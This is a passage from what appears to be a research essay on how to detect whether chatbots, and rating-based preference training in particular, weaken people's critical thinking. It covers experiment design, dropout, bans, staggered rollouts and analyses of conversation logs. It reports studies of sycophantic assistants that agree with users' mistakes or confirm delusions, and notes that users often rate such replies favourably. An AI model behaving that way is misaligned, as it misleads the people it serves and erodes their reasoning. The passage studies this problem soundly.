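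The dose experiment would need about 690 people at each of its four levels to detect a steady decline that reached 0.1 at 64 drafts. Comparing only 1 draft with 64 would take fewer people in total, but would miss a harm that peaked in between. Such a peak is a realistic possibility, since people in Kirk's trial became most attached to moderately friendly models.

The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as no effect. Batista and Griffiths concluded that their ordinary chatbot and the one that confirmed people's guesses were equivalent, but they treated any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalence. With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, so a rate three times as high would still have fallen within that limit. Showing that an effect lies within 0.1 standard deviations of zero would take about 870 people per group, even with the pretest.

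### People who leave, and people who cheat

Dropouts could create a difference as large as the one the experiment is meant to detect. In the number puzzle, 16.1% of people who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. People may have left because the random examples kept contradicting them. A blunt assistant could drive participants away in the same way.

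Suppose 16% of the instruction-tuned group and 2% of the preference-trained group dropped out, and that those who left would have scored half a standard deviation below average. The remaining instruction-tuned group would then score about 0.09 standard deviations higher than the other group, even if neither assistant had affected anyone. To limit this bias, researchers should pay people to take the final tests whether or not they finished the practice sessions, and analyse them in the group they started in. Dropout can be kept low. In Kirk's trial, which paid bonuses for completed weeks, 91% of those who began stayed to the end, and the rate did not depend on which model they used.

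Secret AI use is harder to prevent. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about a third of the people who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway. If 30% of the no-assistant group secretly practised with a chatbot that had the same effect as the experimental one, a true loss of 0.20 would be measured as 0.14, and the study would need twice as many people to detect it. Cheating in the final test would be worse, particularly if people who had just lost an assistant were more likely to do it.

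Participants should take the final tests in a supervised room, or at least let the researchers record their screens, because Wu and colleagues found that some participants' reports of their AI use disagreed with the records. Many participants will also use commercial chatbots in their daily lives. Random assignment spreads this use evenly across the groups at the start, but the experiment will still measure the effect of adding an assistant to people's existing habits. That effect may be small for people who talk to ChatGPT every day, if doing so has already weakened their critical thinking.

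### Who knows what

Participants don't need to know which chatbot they have. *Invisible Saboteurs* did not tell people that some of its chatbots had been made more sycophantic than others. The same approach would work for the three chatbot groups here, and it would protect the comparison that matters most. The people who mark the written test answers shouldn't know anyone's group either.

The effect of access can't be protected in the same way, because people know whether they have an assistant. Liu and colleagues told participants that they were in either a "self-learning" or an "AI-assisted" condition of a study on learning. Such labels could encourage one group to try harder. More neutral wording would help, and the group with the reference text would at least feel that they had received something.

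Participants may also recognise preference-trained answers by their headings, compliments and length. The researchers could ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly had different results from the rest.

### Ethics

The experiment would deliberately give people wrong answers, and it would make some of them reason less well if the worry about chatbots is justified. Naveed and Fain restricted their sycophantic assistants to harmless topics and designed the interface to refuse any others. An experiment that lasts weeks needs stricter limits, because correcting the errors before the last test would reveal what the researchers are studying. Invented cases, such as the collapse of a fictional bridge, would be the safest material because false beliefs about them would harm nobody.

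Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, weekly educational material, and a full explanation at the end. The proposed experiment should include all of these and an independent committee that could stop the experiment if one group's scores fell sharply. Afterwards, the researchers should give participants a list of the wrong answers they had seen and offer them unaided practice.

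### From a small model to a commercial one

An 8-billion-parameter model is much weaker than the assistants most people use. Fixing the conclusions makes it equally accurate in every group, but doesn't make it as fluent or well informed as a leading model. Companies also combine ratings with written principles and automatically checked answers, so the experiment would show what effect training on ratings can have, but not how large that effect is in any particular product. Finding harm would show that the mechanism works in people, but finding none would be less conclusive about commercial models, whose developers may optimise harder.

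The starting model might not be free of raters' tastes either. If an existing chatbot wrote some of the examples used for its instruction tuning, the model could have copied habits that chatbot learned from preference training. The groups would then be more alike, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of preference training. Examples written by people would avoid this problem but cost more.

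AI companies could run a more realistic version of this experiment, since they have their own models from before and after each stage of training. They could offer volunteers a model from either before or after preference training for several months, and let outside researchers test the volunteers' critical thinking. They would probably have to repeat the safety training on the earlier model first, because it might otherwise help with dangerous requests.

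### Which results would support which explanation

| Unaided scores, compared with no assistant | Explanation they would support |
|---|---|
| Equally lower with the text, the instruction-tuned model and the preference-trained model; no change with dose | Offloading: any source of easy answers does the damage |
| Equally lower with both of those models, but not with the text | Something about chatting, whatever the training |
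| Lowest with the preference-trained model and falling with dose; the agreement penalty removes the additional loss | Ratings do harm through agreement |
| Lowest with the preference-trained model and falling with dose; the penalty makes no difference | Ratings do harm through something else, such as length or confidence |
| Lower with full answers from any source, but not with hints | Lack of practice; ratings matter if they make full answers more common |
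| Within 0.1 standard deviations in every group | Little or no harm from this amount of use |
| Higher with the preference-trained model than with the instruction-tuned one | Preference training helps people's reasoning, contrary to the claim |

The real results would probably be less clear-cut. Scores might be 0.10 lower with the text, 0.12 lower with the instruction-tuned model and 0.20 lower with the preference-trained one. In that case, 0.12 of the loss would come from access to easy answers and 0.08 from preference training. A company could then prevent up to two-fifths of the loss by changing how it trains its assistant, but preventing the rest would require changing how people use it.

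The two experiments could also give conflicting results. If the preference-trained model did harm but scores didn't fall as the dose rose, the 64 drafts might have been too similar, or training might have changed the answers more than selection can. Researchers could check by measuring how much each method changed the answers. If the changes were about equally large and only training did harm, some other effect of the training would be a more likely cause than the reward model's preferences.

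## How could a decline across a whole population be detected?

If chatbots weaken people's critical thinking a little each year, a month-long trial will almost certainly not detect it. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), for instance, participants took parts of a standard intelligence test before and after four weeks of puzzles and reading exercises, which some did with ChatGPT. They had eight sessions of 30 to 60 minutes, so nobody practised with the chatbot for more than about eight hours.

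If regular use lowered scores by 0.05 standard deviations a year, the loss after a month would be about 0.004. By the formula in the previous section, researchers would need about 900,000 people in each group to detect it. After five years the loss would be 0.25, and about 250 people per group would be enough. But few people would agree to let a researcher control whether they use AI for five years. Researchers must instead find situations in which something other than personal choice affects who uses AI, or which AI they use.

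### Encouraging people to use AI, or to give it up

Researchers can randomly choose half of a large group and either encourage them to use an assistant, with reminders or a free subscription, or pay them to give one up. They then compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other half, whether or not people did as they were asked.

Suppose encouragement raises use from 50% to 80% and lowers average scores by 0.03 standard deviations. The other 70% of people would have behaved the same way in either case, so the whole loss must come from the 30% whom the encouragement moved:

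effect on the people it moved = −0.03 / 0.30 = −0.10

This division is valid only if encouragement affects scores solely through AI use. If the reminders also distracted people and lowered their scores by 0.01 standard deviations, dividing by 0.30 would turn that into an error of 0.03. Encouragement must also not put anyone off using AI, and people who receive it must not pass it on to the comparison group. Even then, the result applies only to people who respond to encouragement, and they may not include the most devoted users.

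The design also needs many participants. Detecting an average loss of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,400 people per group, or 8,900 with a good pretest. If everyone did as the researchers asked, the average loss would be 0.10 standard deviations, and 1,570 people per group would be enough without a pretest.

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) shows how imprecise an estimate can be when the encouragement is weak and the sample is small. Before a midterm exam in Chile, Gallegos emailed a random third of 303 econometrics students to promote a chatbot built for their course. The emails raised the share who knew about it by 21 percentage points and the share who had used it by 11. Midterm scores were 0.05 standard deviations higher among the emailed students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing that difference by the rise in awareness gives an estimated effect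 of 0.25 standard deviations from knowing about the chatbot, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 lower to 1.3 higher, which includes both a large harm and a large benefit.

Paying people to abstain can change their behaviour much more. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, they also felt more competent than the other group, but the study did not test anyone's reasoning.

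Such a test would be easy to add but harder to interpret. Two weeks without AI might not be enough for people to regain a habit they had lost over two years, so finding no improvement wouldn't rule out a loss. Dropout is another problem, since about 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

### Introducing AI at different times

A school system or an employer that can't give everyone an assistant at once could choose at random who gets it first. Suppose average scores fall from 500 to 492 in schools that have the assistant and from 498 to 495 in schools still waiting. The estimated effect is −8 − (−3) = −5 points. This assumes that without the assistant, scores in both groups of schools would have changed by the same amount, which random selection makes much more likely. The Polish endoscopy study had no waiting clinics for comparison.

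The comparison is possible only while some schools are still waiting for the assistant. If the last school gets it a year after the first, the researchers can't directly measure an effect that takes two years to appear.

Researchers also need to estimate the effect of access to an assistant separately from the effect of its use, because people who are given one vary in how much they use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which 17.9% of the customer-service agents given an AI assistant never used its suggestions, while 6.2% used them in every chat. Researchers can calculate the effect of use from the effect of access with the same division as in an encouragement study.

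The longest-running evidence comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. Students decided for themselves when to start using AI, and use rose from almost nothing to about 80% during the study. The paper compared how students' scores changed after they first used AI with how scores changed among students who never did. Homework scores rose by 18% of the average, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. For entrance exams, which cover several years of material, the loss reached its full size only among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. That loss was 24% for the high-school exam and 18% for the university exam.

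If this is right, even the 45-day follow-up described earlier was far too short. But students who start using AI may differ from those who don't. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes notes that the fall in monthly exam scores was 1.4 standard deviations, extraordinarily large for education research. Demombynes suggests that some students may have turned to AI after their parents moved away for work, which could have lowered their scores anyway.

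Strömberg and colleagues reply to both points. Averaging scores over seven to nine subjects roughly halves the spread between students, so by the usual measure the loss is about half as large. Only five students who did not use AI ever had a fall of 20% over six months, so family troubles can't explain most of the loss, though they could explain some of it.

The two-year build-up is less certain than the fall in monthly scores. Most students sat an entrance exam only once during the study, so the pattern comes from comparing early and late starters, not from following the same students over time. Few students used AI in 2023, and those who did had weaker chatbots. The loss was small among AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did. That fits the offloading explanation, since the loss apparently came from skipping the work.

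### Outages and bans

An outage or a ban takes AI away from people who did not choose to give it up. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 31 March until late April 2023 over privacy concerns. To measure the ban's effect, researchers have to assume that Italians would otherwise have behaved like people in neighbouring countries, and that the ban stopped them using AI.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on the code-sharing site GitHub, over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it began. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day. Experienced programmers' overall output barely changed, though they did slightly less routine work.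 An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasized a brief fall in how often Italians released software.

The second assumption is doubtful. Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub's coding assistant remained available in Italy, and people could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. There are signs that many did. *Beyond Code* (2025) makes the comparison more convincing by also looking at what happened when Italy lifted the ban, because an effect that appears with a ban and disappears when the ban is lifted is harder to attribute to another cause.

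To detect a decline in critical thinking, researchers would have to compare people's unaided work during a ban or outage with their work from before they had AI. Even a perfectly enforced ban would not reveal a decline without that comparison. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the country's April 2023 ChatGPT ban than foreign analysts covering the same firms. Analysts who had lost a useful tool would do that even if they reasoned as well as ever. ChatGPT was also only four months old then, so hardly anyone could have been using chatbots for years. An outage now would be more informative, if researchers had a test ready to send out the same day.

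### When the model changes

Encouragement, staggered introduction and bans all change whether people use an assistant. If scores fall with use, the cause could be the easy availability of answers, however the assistant was trained. Of these events, only a sudden change in a model's behaviour varies the training while people keep their access. If a company suddenly made its assistant much more agreeable, and its users' unaided reasoning then declined relative to that of people using other assistants, the training would be a likely cause.

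Measuring the effect of a change to an assistant requires that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, and that users did not switch assistants because of the change. Updates rarely meet the first condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed several things at once, and it lasted only a few days, too short a time to alter users' habits.

When an update changes only the preference training, a company could deliberately keep a random share of ordinary users on the older version for several months and invite both groups to take the same unaided test. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit 17,400 people per group, which would be hard for a university.

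### What conversation logs show

Companies also have records of what people ask and how the assistant responds. The most relevant analysis is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

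The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When checked against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
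|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Milder cases were much more common, with each kind occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Beliefs were most often at risk because the assistant agreed with what the user already thought, and seldom because it made things up. Users had mostly asked for the validation, verdicts and scripts they got.

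Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's scripts or adopted its value judgements, which they often regretted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, so even ratings collected later might not reveal that kind of harm.

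A company that trained directly on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Anthropic had trained its reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the model did not favour disempowering replies as strongly as users did. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the share of such replies did not change much.

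In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The new models may not be the cause, because the rise continued over several months instead of coming all at once, and the kinds of people who rated conversations may have changed. Anthropic adds that, as models improve, users may complain less about simple failures, which would make other problems a larger share of the ratings.

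None of these figures measures critical thinking. Sharma and colleagues say that disempowerment concerns what happens to people rather than what they are capable of, and that losing a skill is not always disempowering. They studied only Claude. Because they examined each conversation separately, they could not tell whether a user later checked an answer or asked a friend.

Research on other companies' logs also shows what people delegate to chatbots, but not whether they could still do it themselves. Chatterji and colleagues sorted more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by use and found that practical guidance, information and writing were the most common.

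### What companies would have to share

Chat logs don't show what people do after they close the chat, which is when a loss of critical thinking would matter most. Someone who asks fewer questions than last year may have learned the subject, lost interest or moved to another chatbot. To tell these explanations apart, outside researchers would need to link each volunteer's chat history with the results of tests taken without AI.

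An education company has come closest to this. Rismanchian and colleagues, most of whom work for McGraw Hill, had both practice records and supervised test results from its mathematics platform. They had 3.2 million practice records, but their finding about lost knowledge depends on only 6,698 answers to supervised questions. Companies have plenty of data on use but few measurements of what people can do alone.

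An AI company would have to provide months or years of volunteers' history, the model version behind each answer, and a record of which users it had randomly assigned to which version. It would also have to keep the data long enough. Anthropic stores ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in rated ones. Users seem fairly willing to share data. In Zhao's follow-up survey, 326 of 442 people shared records of when and how much they had used ChatGPT.

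Researchers can sometimes study conversations without seeing them. They could send a company instructions for classifying the conversations and get back only scores for each volunteer, such as how often the assistant gave a full solution or agreed with a mistake. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own logs. Outsiders should choose the analyses and be free to publish the results, because a company has an interest in which findings appear.

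### Running out of people who don't use AI

Zhao and colleagues warn that experiments on new users will become harder as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks. In Gallegos's course, about 95% of the comparison group for the final exam already used some AI tool for studying. People who still avoid AI may also be unusual in ways that affect their reasoning, such as being older, poorer or more stubborn.

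If AI weakened everyone's reasoning equally, comparing chatbot users with non-users would show no difference. Even people who never use a chatbot may be affected through their teachers, colleagues and reading. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) has a similar problem. It compared how often people said words that ChatGPT uses unusually often with how often they said other words. This comparison works only if ChatGPT did not affect how often people said the other words, but it may have changed the way people speak in general.

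Researchers can partly avoid the problem by changing how people use AI instead of whether they use it. Before the final exam, Gallegos emailed a new random half of the students, advising them to treat the course chatbot as a tutor and check its answers. That half scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the rest. Researchers can also compare tasks within the same population. Rismanchian and colleagues compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with problems they could not. This method misses any harm that spreads to both kinds of task.

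### Why national test scores can't settle it

If AI use lowered the scores of 80% of students by 0.1 standard deviations, the national average would fall by 0.08 standard deviations. Pandemic school closures, smartphones, a new curriculum or a change in who takes the test could easily produce or hide a change of that size. Researchers could not tell from a falling average whether AI or one of these other factors was responsible, let alone whether AI had lowered scores by making answers easy to get or because it was trained on ratings.

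A steady average would not rule out harm either, because some students may learn less while others learn more. Huntington-Klein (2026), in *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance*, improved on a simple trend by comparing areas. ChatGPT use dropped in the summers of 2023 and 2024, and Huntington-Klein took a larger drop in an area as a sign that its students used ChatGPT heavily for schoolwork. Heavy use had no meaningful effect on those areas' average high-school test scores. A loss as large as the one in the Chinese county should still have been visible in these averages, unless these students used ChatGPT much less or in better ways.

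School tests mostly measure what students have learned, and they leave out adults, who do much of the reasoning about jobs, money and health. A better national measure would be to give a new random sample of teenagers and adults the same kinds of error-finding questions every year or two, under supervision, and ask how they use AI. This couldn't show how well people reasoned before 2022, but it could detect any later decline.
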